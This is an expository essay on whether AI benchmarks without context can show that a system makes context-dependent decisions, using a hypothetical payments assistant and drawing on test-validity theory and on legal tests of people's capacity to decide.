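# Whether capability tests run without context show that an AI system can make decisions that depend on context

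## What a context-free test is and what it is asked to show

People judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, such as a mathematics problem, a medical exam question or a piece of code to repair. Developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to release, and organisations use them to judge whether it can take over some of their work, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. Much of that work consists of decisions whose right answer depends on who is asking, what the rules permit and what will happen afterwards. Whether a score on self-contained tasks supports any claim about such decisions is partly an empirical question and partly a logical one, and specialists in educational testing had worked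 on the logical question long before anyone tested a language model.

Suppose a company's payment software has put a supplier's payment on hold, and a member of staff asks the accounts department's AI assistant to release it. The assistant may normally do so after checking the payment against an invoice, but it must not if the supplier's account carries a fraud flag. The request is worded the same way in both cases. Whether to release the payment is therefore a context-dependent decision, because the correct answer can change while the stated task stays the same. Context means the facts outside the stated task that can change the correct answer, such as the flag, the authority of the person asking and the consequences of a wrong release.

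### Capability, competence and performance

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions. An AI assistant that can match payments to invoices when it receives both as clean text has that capability under those conditions, but may not have it when the invoice is a crooked scan. Carro and colleagues, following *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), call the background conditions of a test its "operational context". Their examples are technical: how the tester accesses the model, and the model's settings, tools and computing budget. They do not include the user's authority or the consequences of the answer.

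A system is competent if it reliably makes correct decisions across the situations in which people will use it. This is a stricter standard than capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, treats a question as within a model's capability if the model can reach a correct answer in several attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time therefore has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. That is useful to someone who can check ten answers and keep a correct one, but an accounts department can't retry a decision after it has released a payment to a fraudster.

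A single pass rate can blur the difference between a model's ceiling (the share of tasks it solves at least once) and its floor (the share it solves every time). *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. If the model solves nine tasks on every attempt, its ceiling and floor are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, its ceiling stays at 90% but its floor drops to zero.

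Performance is what a system did on one occasion, and it may show more or less than the system's competence. The distinction comes from linguistics and cognitive science, where competence means the underlying capacity, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Competence in this sense is closer to capability than to reliable decisions in use, but their warning that a single pass or failure does not settle whether a capacity exists still applies. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A model may fail it because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer. A model may also pass because the test items and their answers were in its training data.

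### How testers bracket context

A context-free test can bracket context, which means deliberately leaving it out to measure an ability on its own. In the payments example, each item would contain a payment and an invoice, and the system would judge whether they match without any information about the account. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, is a context-free test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning that uses grade-school word problems and scores answers by exact match. The questions come from nobody in particular, and the answers have no consequences. Leaving out this context matters little for arithmetic, because the sum is the same whoever wants it.

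A tester can also include the context but hold it fixed. For example, every account in the test might be in good standing, and every user might have the authority to release payments. The screen may show the account's status, but because the status never varies, an assistant gets the same score whether it reads the status or ignores it.

The tester may also supply only the facts that somebody has already judged relevant. An item might read, "The supplier's account carries a fraud flag. Should the payment go out?" Someone has found the flag in the records and decided that it matters. In the office, the flag may be in another program or in last week's email, among fifty facts that have no bearing on the payment. Suppose the assistant finds the flag in 80% of such cases, acts on it correctly 95% of the time when it does, and releases the payment whenever it misses the flag. Its accuracy on flagged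 accounts is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, but it would score 95% on a test with the flag written into the question. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a legal test with the same limit. Each question comes with a fixed set of materials, so the score is no evidence that the model can find current law or tell a controlling case from one that is merely similar.

Testers have good reasons for working this way, some of them historical. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much early work on AI. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After years of disappointment with promises on that scale, the agency needed to know whether anything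 was improving. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which set one concrete problem, provided public data for building a model, and scored the model on data its builders had not seen. Everyone was tested on the same items, so the scores were comparable, and anyone could repeat the test a year later.

Cost is another reason to test without context. A computer can mark an item with a fixed reference answer for almost nothing, whereas a realistic simulation of an accounts office needs records, users, and someone to work out afterwards whether each decision was right. Realism also makes failures hard to interpret. If the assistant wrongly releases a payment in the simulation, it may have missed the flag, misunderstood the policy or pressed the wrong button. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to control for side tasks of this sort, because a strict output format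 or a gap in background knowledge can make a model fail an item meant to measure its reasoning.

### Two kinds of case and one score

Call the payments to unflagged accounts kind A and the payments to flagged accounts kind B. Let p be the share of kind A in the office's real work, and let sA and sB be the assistant's accuracy on each kind. Then:

accuracy in use = p·sA + (1 − p)·sB

Suppose that 70% of the cases in the office are of kind A (p = 0.7), and that the assistant scores 95% on a test containing only kind A. If we generously assume that it does as well on those cases in the office, they contribute 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 to its overall accuracy. The other 30% of cases can contribute anything from 0 to 0.30, so accuracy in use lies between 66.5% and 96.5%. For 90% overall accuracy, the assistant would need to get about 78% of those other cases right (sB), and the test provides no evidence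 about whether it would.

Adding more test items does not help much. With 200 items, the sampling error on a score of 95% is about three percentage points in each direction, which stretches the range for accuracy in use to roughly 64–99%. With 20,000 items, the error shrinks to about 0.3 points and the range to 66.3–96.7%. The width of the range falls only from 34 points to 30, and no number of additional items will get it below 30. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sample size among the conditions for inferring a model's expected error, meaning its average error over the whole population from which the test items came. More items bring the measured average closer to that one, but if the population contains no flagged accounts, the average does not reflect the model's errors on them.

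Reynolds makes the point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. In the same way, "releases payments when it should" and "releases payments" fit every item of kind A equally well, but imply different behavior at the first flagged account.

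An assistant that ignores the flag might release whatever it is asked to release and enter the wrong amount one time in twenty. It would score 95% on kind A and 0% on kind B. A test of kind A alone would not distinguish it from a careful assistant with the same score. Adding flagged accounts and reporting a single total is not enough, because a total of 66.5% could equally come from an assistant that is mediocre at everything. A separate score for kind B is better, but an assistant that refuses every request would get 100% on it.

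Paired cases expose an assistant that always releases the payment or always refuses it. The tester presents the same request twice, with the same user, amount and invoice, changes only the flag, and gives credit only when both answers are right, so either assistant scores zero. Because nothing else differs within a pair, errors on the flagged cases can't be explained by those cases happening to be harder.

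Results need to be reported for each pair, because averages can hide them. Reynolds cites a data set by Zhang and colleagues that adds irrelevant context to benchmark items. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median size of the net change in score was under 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average change per item, ignoring direction, was nearly 6.8 points, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. The comparisons overlap in their items and in the ancestry of the models, so they are not 32 independent findings, but they do show that the average score can be stable when individual answers are not. The fault in those comparisons was that answers changed when the context should have made no difference, whereas the fault with the fraud flag is that answers stay the same when the context should change them.

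The problem is worse when the relevant context is rare. If only one payment in a hundred goes to a flagged account, accuracy in use must lie between 94.05% and 95.05%. An assistant that releases every fraudulent payment would still score within this seemingly excellent range. Accuracy counts every decision equally, but some errors matter more than others to the people who bear the losses.

One fair reply is to narrow the use instead of widening the test. If the assistant receives only unflagged accounts, then p is 1 and accuracy in use is sA. Reynolds works through a constructed example in which a law firm limits use in a similar way. Its assistant drafts memos on two questions of employment law, whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice is reasonable, and a lawyer reviews every memo. Of 200 memos on each question, one on termination clauses and 18 on notice still contain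 a serious defect after review. The firm tolerates a defect rate of 3%. Allowing for sampling error, only the termination clause memos meet that limit, so the firm can authorise the assistant for that question and refuse it for notice. Pooling the memos would have given a defect rate of 4.75%, which describes neither question. Narrowing the use works only if requests are sorted reliably before they reach the assistant, and that sorting is itself a context-dependent decision, now made by a person or a rule.

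### From a score to a decision

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test made up of unflagged accounts may have high construct validity as a test of matching payments to invoices, but very low validity as a test of judging when to release a payment. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing in the United States, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, likewise tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, not to the test itself.

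Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure for writing out every inference between the test and its use, then looking for evidence for each. He usually names four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *The interpretation-use argument*, an article on assessment design, quotes him as calling these "examples and not … a checklist". The four inferences look like this for the payments assistant.

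| Inference | What it claims | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect what the assistant did | The marking program accepts a release of the wrong amount |
| Generalisation | Other items of the same kind would give about the same score | The sample is too small, or the model met the items in training |
| Extrapolation | The assistant will do as well on the payments the office really handles | The office handles flagged accounts and the test had none |
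| Decision | The company should let the assistant release payments unchecked | One wrong release costs more than a hundred delays |

Missing context weakens extrapolation, which *It does not have to be either or!*, an article on assessing doctors, describes as the inference to how a candidate would perform on different tasks in different contexts, including real practice. The boundary between extrapolation and generalisation depends on what the test's designers set out to cover. Generalisation, according to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), covers the tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included. If the designers meant to cover all held payments but the test included none involving flagged accounts, the sample is bad and generalisation has already failed. If they meant to cover only held payments involving unflagged accounts, generalisation can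 be perfect and the whole gap is in extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" only for the step to other benchmarks and call the step to the task in general "conceptualization".

Earlier errors carry over into the decision, which must also meet requirements of its own. Freiesleben and Zezulka, adapting Kane, require that the rule for acting on a score reflect the costs and benefits of the action, treat groups of people fairly and cause no wider harm. Even if the extrapolation were sound, the company would still have to decide how many suppliers it is willing to delay to prevent one fraud.

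Assessments of people often lack evidence for the same inferences. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* applies the four inferences to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. Clear definitions of each item support the scoring, and agreement between independent raters supports generalisation. Extrapolation has partial support, because the test used a working robot and the checklist came from expert practice. The decision has the least support. The evidence justifies using the checklist to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, claims evidence only for parts of scoring and generalisation.

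More evidence for the early steps cannot make up for a gap in the later ones. Reynolds adds that a benchmark and a workplace study may each be sound but still not support a combined conclusion, if they concern different versions of the system, different cases or different outcomes. A company can avoid most of these steps by testing the system on a sample of its own work. For the payments assistant, that would mean testing it on a few hundred logged requests, with enough flagged accounts among them to score separately, before giving it authority to release anything. A good result would support a narrower claim, about this assistant in this office until either changes, but would not validate the benchmark.

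## What a benchmark score can support

It helps to know what a benchmark's designers meant to measure before asking whether its scores carry over to an accounts office, but many designers leave this unclear. Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024, filtered out unsuitable ones by keyword and then with a language model, and read the remaining 522 themselves.

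About 78% of the 445 papers defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term (such as "harmlessness") has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of the papers with a widely accepted definition.

Benchmarks often used whatever test items were convenient. About 12% took all their items from existing data, and another 27% took some. Only 17% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Using convenient items can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

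Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Of the papers, 53% gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16% reported uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, keep other abilities out of the score, sample items representatively, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have met the items in training, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. A designer could do all this and still produce a context-free test, because most of the advice concerns the link between the items and the named ability. Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They call the benchmark generally valid for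 grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating its score as evidence of logical reasoning.

The percentages that depend on judgement are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

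### The case for a general ability

A defender of benchmarks can concede most of these faults and still trust the scores. If the same models consistently score highest on tests with different faults, something other than the faults probably explains it. The obvious candidate is a general ability that applies to any task, including untested ones. Psychologists have argued this way about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

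The usual way to make the argument precise is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, and f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, called factors, that can't be observed directly. The numbers in L, called loadings, measure how strongly each ability affects each test. The term e covers whatever is peculiar to a single test, such as confusing wording or an awkward answer format. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests.

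With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests that each load at 0.8 correlate at 0.64. The factor accounts for 64% of the variance in each test, and the other 36% is specific to that test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis, explains which correlations between test scores would be evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz. If every test correlates equally with every other, the scores are evidence of an ability to do well on benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

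Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on this factor, and size explained about 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is a proxy for size.

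His results support the weaker conclusion that size explains part of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a model that includes size and relates abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor disappeared because of the curve, not because of size.

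Kearns also tried to predict each task from the other 18. He fitted the prediction to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the task being predicted and tested it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but both had less than half the error of the prediction from size. A model's results on 18 tasks therefore contain information about its result on the nineteenth that its size does not, as someone who believes in general ability would expect. But all 19 tasks are multiple-choice puzzles, and Kearns himself calls them contrived.

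Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed more recent data from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools over several steps. Across the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then predicted scores on each of the four work-like benchmarks from the average of the other eleven. That average explained 77% of the variance for configurations not used to fit the prediction.

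This is good evidence that benchmark scores can predict scores on different kinds of benchmark. It probably somewhat overstates how well they do so, because the eleven predictors always included the other three work-like benchmarks. Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four at once, and leaves open whether any of these scores predict performance on real professional tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) supports a similar, more modest claim. It reports an average correlation of 0.67 between scores on benchmarks generated for particular occupations and scores for the same occupations on GDPval, one of the four work-like benchmarks in Zhu's data.

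Release date may also explain some of the agreement. Newer language models are better at most things, so even unrelated abilities would correlate across a leaderboard that mixes old and new models. Release date accounts for about half the variance in Zhu's dominant factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points.

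Even if models have a real general ability, benchmark scores may be of little help to a buyer choosing between two good ones. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers 45 models that process images and text. Their scores on different tasks correlated at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.09 after controlling for each model's average on the remaining tasks. A single general ability would produce this pattern, so the result doesn't count against the claim that one exists. But it also means that if two models are about equally good overall, the one that does better on one task is hardly more likely to do better on another.

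### What agreement between tests leaves open

The defender still needs to get from other benchmarks to decisions in use. Suppose that tests A and B correlate at 0.9 across a group of models. Someone has also measured how well those models make decisions in real use, and finds that good decisions correlate with test A at 0.3. It is tempting to assume that B must correlate with good decisions at about 0.3 too. In fact, the possible range is:

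(0.9 × 0.3) ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.27 ± 0.42

So B's correlation with good decisions could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69.

The range is wide because A and B don't measure exactly the same thing. A accounts for 81% of the variance in B but only 9% of the variance in good decisions, leaving 19% and 91% unaccounted for. If the part of B that A doesn't account for reflects the ability to notice a stray but important fact, B could predict decisions much better than A does. If that part reflects a tendency to answer confidently when the right decision is to stop and ask, a higher score on B could even go with slightly worse decisions.

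The ends of the range are unlikely. If a single general ability explained everything that A, B and good decisions have in common, B's correlation with decision quality would be between 0.27 and 0.33, depending on how strongly A correlates with that ability. B would then account for only about 7% to 11% of the variation in decision quality, which is very little to base a deployment on.

More evidence about decisions would narrow the range. If A and B still correlate at 0.9, B must correlate positively with good decisions once A's correlation with them exceeds 0.44. If the tests correlate at only 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, A's correlation with good decisions would need to exceed 0.61. If nobody has measured decisions, the agreement between A and B places no limit on how well or badly either predicts them, and adding ten more tests that agree with both would not change this.

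Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open models four well-known tests of commonsense and eight further tasks that require similar reasoning in richer passages of text. Scores on the four tests agreed closely, with an average correlation of about 0.92, but they predicted scores on the further tasks unevenly. The significant positive correlations were concentrated on two of the eight tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about the plausibility of physical events. A sarcasm task also correlated with the tests on one of the two scoring measures. For a task about what speakers imply without stating it, several correlations were negative.

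Picking a model by its commonsense score would often have been a mistake. On average, only slightly more than one of the three best models on a commonsense test was also among the three best on a further task. The correlation between tests and tasks also depended on wording. Scores on WinoGrande, one of the four tests, correlated at 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, but for a paraphrased version of WinoGrande the correlation was only 0.35.

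Some of the further tasks had only a few dozen items, and 23 models are too few to separate commonsense from general ability with much confidence. None of the correlations remained significant when Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and other benchmarks. The further tasks were also multiple-choice tests, so they differ less from the original benchmarks than live decisions do.

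The usual collections of benchmarks may also miss some abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that scores on a set of visual pattern puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles, but at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. The 0.87 figure is weak evidence at most, because it comes from just six models and has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.99.

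Even a perfect correlation would not show whether any model is good enough for a company to use, because correlations only compare models with one another. Suppose three payment assistants score 80%, 90% and 95% at matching payments to invoices, and make the right decision on 10%, 20% and 25% of accounts with a fraud flag. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, so the matching test identifies the best assistant, but that assistant still gets three-quarters of the flagged accounts wrong.

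### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a more basic problem is treating a score as a direct measurement. They regard it as an inference that depends on a theory of what being capable means. Evaluators usually adopt such a theory without stating it, and different theories can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

Most benchmarks report the average number of correct answers. This amounts to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and assumes that the errors average to zero. Item response theory instead estimates a model's ability from which questions it answers correctly. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped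 function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Other theories divide ability into skills. They assume which skills each question needs, then infer from the answers which skills the model has mastered.

Jo and Wilson gave seven open-source models eight tasks, with each question worded in several ways, and analysed the answers under four theories to see how much the choice of theory matters. Simple averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, which supports using averages to compare models. Claims about what a particular model could do varied more with the theory. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

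The two skill-based theories produced different scores for social reasoning. In the simpler one, poor film recommendations could only count against a model's social reasoning. The other had a separate skill for world knowledge, which accounted for some of the failures, so the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher. This is only a demonstration with seven models, but it shows that whether a model counts as "good at social reasoning" can depend on which other skills the evaluator includes.

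Jo and Wilson also explain why a large test does not average away the effect of context. They treat a model's result on a question as the sum of its underlying ability, separate shifts for the wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and random error. More questions reduce only the random error. If a long conversation beforehand lowers an assistant's accuracy by ten points, a test without one will overstate the assistant's accuracy in long conversations by ten points, however many questions the test has.

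The paper's own experiment varied the wording but held the context fixed, and it included no long earlier chats. The paper discloses this and proposes an "evaluation card" on which every evaluator would state what a higher score means and which factors stayed fixed. The card would help, but a shift in the score captures only context that makes the same question easier or harder. A fraud flag changes which answer is correct, so testing its effect requires paired cases.

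Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a crude average is fine if it helps developers choose between two versions of a model. They accept this use but reply that the hidden assumptions cause trouble when other people use the scores for something else. The second is that a benchmark only needs to predict real-world results, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. They agree that real-world results are the final test but want interpretable scores as well. For the company with the payments assistant, the second objection is the better guide. A test that reliably predicted wrongful releases would be worth having even if nobody could name the ability behind it. But someone would have to record the assistant's decisions on real payments to show that the test predicts wrongful releases, and most benchmarks lack this kind of evidence.

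### What a pass and a failure show

Passing a test is better evidence that a system can do something than failing is evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) develops this point for dangerous capabilities. If a system finds a certain kind of security flaw, that sets a lower bound on its capability. A failure sets no upper bound, because better tools, further training or a different prompt might produce a success.

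Their main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of them. When another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original score therefore greatly understated what the model could do.

Neither result shows what the system will do elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart say that a system which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A failure may not carry over either. An assistant that fails on crooked scans in the test may work well in an office where every invoice arrives as clean text.

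A benchmark success still gives a lower bound on what a system can do, but Barnett and Thiergart go too far in saying that it "conclusively establishes" a capability. A model can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing. Bean and colleagues note that scores drop significantly when models face newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, which probably means that some of the original success came from exposure to the test. A convincing pass therefore needs fresh questions and more than one success. Even then, it is evidence of the system's best performance, not its worst.

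The claim about upper bounds is also right in principle, but a failure can still be useful if the tester reports the conditions of the test, which Carro and colleagues call the operational context. "Failed with these tools and this budget" is then a legitimate finding. Barnett and Thiergart allow that failures could be informative about misuse if the evaluators were better than any likely attacker at getting the most out of the system, though they doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. The company's position is easier because it will use the assistant in only one configuration. If the assistant releases flagged payments in that configuration, it doesn't matter that a cleverer set-up might have prevented this.

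Barnett and Thiergart were writing about danger, where the worry is what a system could do at its best. For competence, the asymmetry is reversed. One genuine success shows that the assistant can handle a flagged account, but showing that it does so reliably takes many successes, and a few failures can rule it out. If the assistant handles 100 flagged accounts without a wrongful release, its true error rate on such accounts could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To get that upper limit below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 flagged accounts without an error. If one payment in a hundred carries a flag, that would take about 300,000 payments.

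## How the law tests people's capacity to decide

Before an operation, a doctor may have an hour to work out whether a confused patient can make the decision himself, and she can't first watch him make many similar decisions. If she wrongly judges him capable, he may suffer harm that someone else's decision would have prevented. If she wrongly judges him incapable, she takes away his control over his own body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes both mistakes as moral failures.

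English and Irish lawyers call the ability to make a decision "capacity", and Americans often call it "competence". Neither word here means reliably choosing well. Doctors must respect the decision of a patient with capacity even if everyone around him thinks it is terrible. The law presumes that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence against it, but many adults lack it. *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, by the philosophers Fogal and Schwan, cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

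### The statutory test

The modern English test grew out of the case of a man known as C, who had schizophrenia and was in compulsory psychiatric detention. He had a gangrenous foot and refused an amputation that his doctors considered necessary. The judge asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh the risks and needs. He found that C could, so C was free to refuse. Boyle's *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity* traces the test from this case through a Court of Appeal judgment of 1997 to the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales.

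Under section 3 of that Act, people can make a decision for themselves if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision. Someone who cannot do one or more of these lacks capacity for that decision. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* has nearly the same list and details what each element requires.

To understand a decision, a person must grasp the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each available choice and of not choosing. The explanation has to suit the person, so a patient who cannot understand a consent form may still pass if he can follow a drawing. He needs to retain the information only long enough to make a voluntary choice, so forgetting the conversation by evening does not show that he lacked capacity at noon.

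Using or weighing the information means taking it into account when deciding. A patient might recite every risk of going home and still decide without considering them. Finally, the person must be able to communicate the decision by some means, which can include sign language or assistive technology. A stroke patient who thinks clearly but cannot signal at all fails this requirement because nobody can find out what he has decided.

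A finding about capacity covers one decision at one time. Under the Irish Act, someone who lacks capacity on one matter may have it on another, or on the same matter later. A patient may be too drowsy from medication to decide in the morning but able to decide by the afternoon.

For this reason, general tests of mental function have fallen out of favour as tests of capacity. In the mini-mental state examination, for example, patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens. A patient who does the subtraction badly may still be able to decide whether to have her foot amputated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, clinicians still use the examination as a rough check for disorientation, but no longer regard it as an adequate test of whether a patient can make a particular treatment decision.

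Boyle contrasts this functional approach with a status approach, which judges people by their diagnosis, and an outcome approach, which judges them by what they choose. C would probably have failed under either, because he had schizophrenia and refused an operation that might save his life. In 1995 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, rejected both. It objected that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity". Diagnosis still has a limited role in the English Act, since section 2 requires the inability to decide to result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, but having such a condition is not enough to show incapacity.

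### The four abilities

Clinicians commonly use a related model, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum set out in the 1990s. It covers four abilities, which are understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Understanding and expressing a choice closely match elements of the statutory test. Appreciation and reasoning mostly fall under "use or weigh".

Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat what they had told her, including that she might die without the operation, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She refused an amputation, as C did, but she may have lacked the capacity he had, because she apparently didn't believe anything was wrong.

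Disbelief alone does not prove a lack of appreciation. A Christian Scientist may reject a doctor's advice because she believes only prayer can heal her, and the assessor has to distinguish religious conviction from a loss of contact with reality. Some theorists want a stricter standard that requires patients to imagine how each possible future would feel. Most people are bad at this, so it would disqualify many ordinary adults. Definitions of reasoning tend to stay vague for the same reason.

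Under the model, assessors don't judge whether the choice is wise, but they do consider much of its context, including the options, their consequences and the patient's own values. On the usual view, a decision is rational if it fits the person's beliefs and priorities. A patient who puts obedience to God above survival can therefore rationally refuse a blood transfusion, even if his doctors don't share his faith.

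Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that a person can reason consistently towards a choice that is still irrational. Their example is a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because she is terrified of it, although it helped her before and nothing else has worked. They would find her incompetent, judging her choice as most reasonable people would. This standard is risky because most reasonable people might also reject the choice of a long-term dialysis patient who would rather die than continue. Clinicians have largely rejected the standard. This protects people with unusual values but offers little help to someone whose illness has changed what she cares about most.

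### Whether assessors can ignore the outcome

Judges disagree about whether an unwise choice can be evidence that someone lacks capacity. In 2015 an English High Court judge, MacDonald J, stated that the outcome of a decision was not relevant to capacity, and a judge in the Australian state of Victoria took the same position in 2018. Boyle argues that both misread the law. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal accepted that an unusual choice could "tip the balance" if there were other reasons to doubt someone's capacity. In 1997 it held that irrationality does not amount to incapacity but may be evidence of it. The 2005 Act forbids assessors to find someone incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Boyle reads "merely" to imply that an unwise decision can be part of the evidence.

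He also doubts that a complete ban would change much. Doctors tend to presume that patients who accept treatment have capacity, and to assess those who refuse. Two patients with identical abilities can therefore have different rights because only one of them refused. This shows that outcomes influence who gets tested, but not that an assessor must consider them during the test.

Boyle's better argument draws on an example from Natalie Banner, another writer on capacity. A person waiting at traffic lights hears that a lorry is speeding through the red lights, seems to understand, and steps in front of it. An onlooker would reasonably conclude, mainly from what he did, that he had failed to use or weigh the warning. This assumes that he wanted to live. An outcome can therefore be evidence of how someone reached a decision, but only when considered alongside what that person wanted.

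Boyle thinks the best safeguard is to learn about the person's values before drawing conclusions from the choice. His model is MacDonald J's judgment in the 2015 case, about a woman who had attempted suicide and was refusing life-saving dialysis. Doctors gave evidence that she had a personality disorder and failed the functional test. Her daughter said she had always lived for looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle, and did not want to grow old. The judge found that the woman had weighed the relevant factors, including this attitude to life, and could refuse. The same refusal would have been more troubling from someone who had spent years planning for her retirement.

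### One verdict for two questions

The need for a threshold also complicates the verdict. People have the four abilities to different degrees, but a doctor needs a yes or a no, so someone has to decide how much ability is enough. Many clinicians and professional guidelines set a higher threshold when more is at stake. Fogal and Schwan think this practice reveals a flaw in the concept of decision-making capacity itself.

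Fogal and Schwan imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each refuse the amputation of an infected toe. Both are moderately paranoid, distrust their doctors and dislike the idea of losing a toe. Their decisions are equally complex, and they have the four abilities to the same degree. But Hansel has other illnesses that would almost certainly make another bout of sepsis fatal, while Gretel's doctors could treat it. Fogal and Schwan believe that the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. Under the standard approach, this result follows from a finding that Gretel has capacity and Hansel does not.

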